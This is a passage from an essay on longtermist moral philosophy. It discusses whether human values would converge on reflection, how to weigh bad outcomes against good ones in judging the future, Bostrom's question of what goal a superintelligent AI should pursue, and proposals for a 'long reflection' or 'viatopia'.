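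The remaining argument is that theorists already rely on intuitions, as MacAskill did with the Saturation View, so it seems better to consult thousands of people than one philosopher. But theorists use intuitions about which outcome is better, and people don't always want the outcome they consider better. A father might think it would be better to save two strangers than his daughter, and still want to save her. So this argument supports asking many people for their considered judgements more than it supports adding up their wants.

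### Would reflection bring people together?

It matters less which approach comes first if people, on reflection, would come to want whatever the right theory ranks highest. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether this would happen to most people with power, under reasonably good conditions. These people would have to form an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. Someone who helps the poor only because she cares about the poor wouldn't meet the second condition, because she wouldn't change course if she learned that something else did more good.

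MacAskill and Moorhouse first suppose that moral realism is true, so that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks. People are then more likely to reach the same beliefs, but, as in the example of the birthday present, they may not act on them. Better advice might not change this. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken. People might likewise tell superintelligent advisers to reason only within a particular religion, or only as environmentalists. And an argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them today. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

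If anti-realism is true, there are no such facts to discover. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. Accurate convergence would then require everyone else to adopt your present preferences. This is very unlikely, partly because some of those preferences are about you. For example, you want to avoid starving much more than you want people in general to avoid it.

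On a more refined version, the preferences that matter are those you would have after ideal reflection. But people who choose for themselves how to reflect could end up with different preferences, as the two versions of Lena did. A single objectively correct way to reflect would avoid this, but it would be the sort of standard that leads people to doubt realism.

Even two people who became classical utilitarians might disagree about what happiness is, which brains or computers produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. If there were 30 independent questions like these, and the two had a 90% chance of agreeing on each, they would have only about a 4% chance of agreeing on all 30.

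How much this matters depends on how much value each disagreement loses. If one wrong answer loses most of the achievable value, partial agreement isn't worth much. But on an easygoing theory, the two could disagree about several questions and the outcome could still satisfy both. The pessimistic conclusion therefore relies on MacAskill and Moorhouse's earlier argument that most theories are fussy.

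### Is shared human nature enough?

Many people expect that humans would agree with each other after enough reflection, even if aliens and AI systems wouldn't. This view has some support. Humans have similar emotions and descend from people who had to cooperate in groups. When people change their minds after careful thought, they can often give reasons that would have persuaded their earlier selves. Many of us would also rather entrust the future to someone who would work hard to find out what is right than to someone who merely shares our current opinions. That would be an odd choice if we expected the person's conclusions to be arbitrary.

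But these signs of agreement don't show how far it would go. A society that values only paperclips and one that values only staples might both conclude that stealing is wrong and that resources should go where they are most useful, because these rules would help each make more of what it values. They would still never agree about what to make. Humans could likewise agree about honesty and fairness but still disagree about what is ultimately worth pursuing.

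MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three scenarios, all of which assume good conditions for reflection:

- **Almost no convergence:** beings with different preferences end up with different values.
- **Human convergence:** humans mostly agree with each other, but not with aliens or AI systems.
- **Broad convergence:** a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AI systems reach the same values.

They think human convergence is less plausible than many people believe. If only a very narrow range of futures is nearly as good as possible, human nature is too vague to pick it out. Something else would have to lead people to the same answer. Perhaps the arguments for it are much stronger, or perhaps anyone who has a good experience can tell that it is good. Either of these would probably influence other kinds of minds too.

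This reasoning seems right if people have to agree very precisely, but weaker if rough agreement is enough. Some people also don't mind whether aliens or AI systems would agree with them. In the EA Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might seem empty even if those successors reflected a lot and did nothing humans would find offensive. Other people think a great future has to be radically different from humanity today. Moorhouse suspects that the two groups could disagree profoundly about what should follow advanced AI, even though both want to prevent many of the same catastrophes.

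MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should act much more as though broad convergence were true than as though there were almost none, mainly because they expect most people can achieve more if it is true. They give the example of someone who has a billionth of all the power in the world. With almost no convergence, the future might achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if this person controlled everything. If this person spent their life seeking power and ended up with a hundred times as much, the fraction would rise to only a millionth.

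With broad convergence, a surviving civilisation might achieve 10% of what it could. Raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then add 0.1 × 0.00001, also a millionth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think someone who devoted their life to this could raise the chance by more.

The example works for most people, but not for someone who could gain vastly more power. The head of a government or an AI company might be able to multiply their power by a million. If there were almost no convergence, that would gain them 1% of achievable value, which is as much as raising humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points would add under broad convergence. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this exception and say there may be other arguments against seeking power. Those arguments matter a lot, because the exception applies to the people whose ambitions could do the most harm.

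The comparison also assumes that the best feasible future is equally valuable in each scenario, which MacAskill doubts. If there is almost no convergence, he expects that reflection would leave him with values closer to common sense, so much less would be at stake for him. This gives him another reason to focus on broad convergence, but it doesn't apply to someone who would care about distant galaxies either way.

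If people's views would broadly converge on reflection, helping them reflect well is useful whichever approach comes first. If their views would hardly converge at all, reflection will never produce a ranking that everyone shares, and people will have to settle for fair terms or moral trades.

### Weighing bads against goods

One way to combine the approaches is to ask separately what matters and what is likely to happen. David Althaus, who worked with Caviola on the population ethics experiments, has suggested comparing two ratios. The first is how much more important it is to reduce bad things than to increase good things. At 100:1, preventing one unit of suffering matters as much as creating 100 units of flourishing. The second is how many units of good someone expects the future to contain for each unit of bad.

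If someone gives a unit of bad 100 times the weight of a unit of good and expects 1,000 units of good for each unit of bad, the future is worth 1,000 − 100 = 900, so it is well worth having. If they expect only 10 units of good, it is worth 10 − 100 = −90, which is worse than extinction.

The table adds an 80% chance that humanity survives. In each row, the weight is 100:1, a surviving civilisation contains one unit of bad, and extinction is worth 0.

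| Goods expected per unit of bad | Value if humanity survives | Gain from removing the extinction risk | Gain from removing the bads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 10 | −90 | −18 | 80 |

Preventing extinction is the better project in the first row but harmful in the last, even though the person's values are the same. Different values can change the result just as much. In Caviola and colleagues' first experiment, participants wanted about three happy people for each unhappy one. With a weight of 3:1, even the future in the last row would be worth having, at 10 − 3 = 7.

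Ethical argument and trade-off surveys can both help set the weight, while models of what people will do with their resources can help set the expectation. This division is sensible, but the expectation also depends partly on what someone counts as good. A hedonist might count blissful computer programs as an enormous good, while someone else might give them no value. They could agree about everything that will happen and still expect very different ratios of good to bad. Althaus therefore suggests comparing suffering with human flourishing, because most value systems count both.

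Averaging the ratios can also be misleading. Suppose someone gives a unit of bad 100 times the weight of a unit of good, and thinks that good-to-bad ratios of 1,000:1 and 10:1 are equally likely. If both futures contain one unit of bad, they are worth 900 and −90, so their average value is 405. If both contain 1,000 units of good, they are worth 900 and −9,000, so the average is −4,050. One therefore also has to estimate how much good and bad each future would contain.

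Althaus suspects that there are more futures almost everyone would consider terrible than futures almost everyone would consider wonderful. If so, people may be able to agree on what to prevent long before they agree on what to aim for.

### What people would want, or what is right?

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom treats the question of priority as a choice of goal for an extremely powerful AI. One option is Yudkowsky's proposal to follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Bostrom thinks this might win wide support because people with opposite views can each expect it to favour them. For example, a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could both accept it, because each is sure that people who understood more would come to share their beliefs. At least one of them is wrong, but they might not need to fight beforehand over whose beliefs the AI should follow.

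The alternative is to have the AI work out what is morally right and do it. Nobody would then need to decide whose wishes to include or how much agreement is enough. It would also offer protection if humanity's wishes would be cruel even after reflection. For example, if the AI acted only where people broadly agreed, a few people could block protection for animals or digital minds.

The danger is that people might hate what is right. If the right action is whichever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might turn all the matter it could reach into whatever generates pleasure most efficiently. Human brains are unlikely to be the most efficient way to do that, so everyone would probably die.

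Bostrom also considers combining the two by having the AI do what humanity's extrapolated wishes favour, as long as that is morally permissible. People would get most of what they want if morality forbids only a few things, such as murder and slavery, but they would have no say if it permits only the best possible action.

Bostrom is drawn to a compromise that sets aside the Milky Way for humans and animals and devotes the other hundred billion or so galaxies to pleasure. He says someone who chose this could still be giving great weight to morality, since the loss is a tiny fraction of the total. The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), he points out that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens elsewhere seems irrelevant. Within the Milky Way, the compromise could mean that 10²⁴ beings thrive instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones.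 He compares this to murder, which we wouldn't excuse because seven billion other people were still alive. Häggström nonetheless admits that he shares Bostrom's preference.

Moral uncertainty may offer a better defence of the compromise. Someone who isn't sure that only pleasure matters might give some credence to the view that a flourishing human civilisation achieves nearly all possible value. If the gap between extinction and the best feasible future counts equally on both views, a credence of about one in a hundred billion in this second view is enough to justify the compromise. But if each happy life counts equally on both, the second view must be at least 10²¹ times as likely as the pleasure view. These two ways of putting the theories on a common scale correspond to Bostrom's fractions and Häggström's head counts, respectively, and neither is obviously correct.

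### Postponing the verdict

Perhaps people don't have to answer these questions yet. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes Toby Ord's proposal for a "long reflection". Once humanity had made itself safe from existential catastrophe, it would take its time working out which kind of future would be best.

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) offers a more general version. A viatopia is a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Just as a teenager who doesn't know what to do with their life can still see that a good education will help, a society can identify things that would be useful whatever it ended up aiming for. MacAskill's examples include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that people would choose better if they kept many options open, were able and motivated to reflect on their values, and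 debated in ways that let better arguments win. These arrangements also need to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

MacAskill contrasts this approach with designing an ideal society and aiming straight for it. Past generations were confident about their utopias, many of which now look dystopian. He also contrasts this approach with "protopianism", which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks protopianism won't be enough when superintelligent AI arrives, because many huge problems will come at once. People will have to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to make the world more secure.

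A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* was more sympathetic to steady improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that people who aim for a near-best future will probably miss it. The reader would rather change institutions, technologies and even human psychology so that society reliably improves, even if it never gets close to the best future.

Whether that is wise depends on the theory, as it does with the guaranteed common-sense utopia. Reliable progress towards a merely very good future can be attractive on a bounded view, but it looks unwise on a linear one.

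Theorists and preference modellers could both support a viatopia, because it would give theorists time to find their mistakes and let everyone else form better-informed preferences. But a viatopia isn't neutral. People who want humanity to stay human forever may not want to keep every option open. And someone who weighs bad 100 times as heavily as good, and expects ten units of good for each unit of bad, won't welcome a lower risk of extinction unless reflection has a high enough chance of greatly improving the future. If reflection would either raise the ratio of good to bad to 1,000:1 or leave it unchanged, with the same amount of bad in both cases, the chance of improvement would have to be above about 9% for survival to be worthwhile.

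The most practical objection is that some decisions can't wait. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* points out that the plan assumes people can remove almost all risk of extinction before they make any choice that might lead to vast suffering, such as putting a slave-owning oligarchy in charge of the galaxy. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Long reflection* describes a related criticism, that making humanity that safe would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about settling space, governing the world and enhancing human minds, the very decisions people were supposed to discuss during the reflection. For instance, a world government strong enough to stop anyone from engineering a plague might also be strong enough to decide who controls other star systems.

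One reply is that people can act before they finish reflecting, as long as they are confident enough about the broad shape of a good future before taking each irreversible step. This makes the proposal more realistic, but people have to judge which steps are irreversible and how much confidence is enough. They can't do that without at least a rough ranking of futures, so they can't postpone the whole question.

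They also have to decide when to stop and think. In the discussion thread, one participant argued for pausing AI development now, because many chances to improve the future will come early and won't come again. Another replied that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI systems are capable enough to help with the thinking, and said they would rather have an international pause in two years than one now. By then, though, a company or government that didn't wait might already have made some of the choices.

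Some early decisions could be temporary. A treaty that divides up star systems could expire after 50 years unless the next generation renews it, which would leave that generation free to use whatever it had learned. But an expiry date wouldn't help with self-copying probes that nobody could call back.
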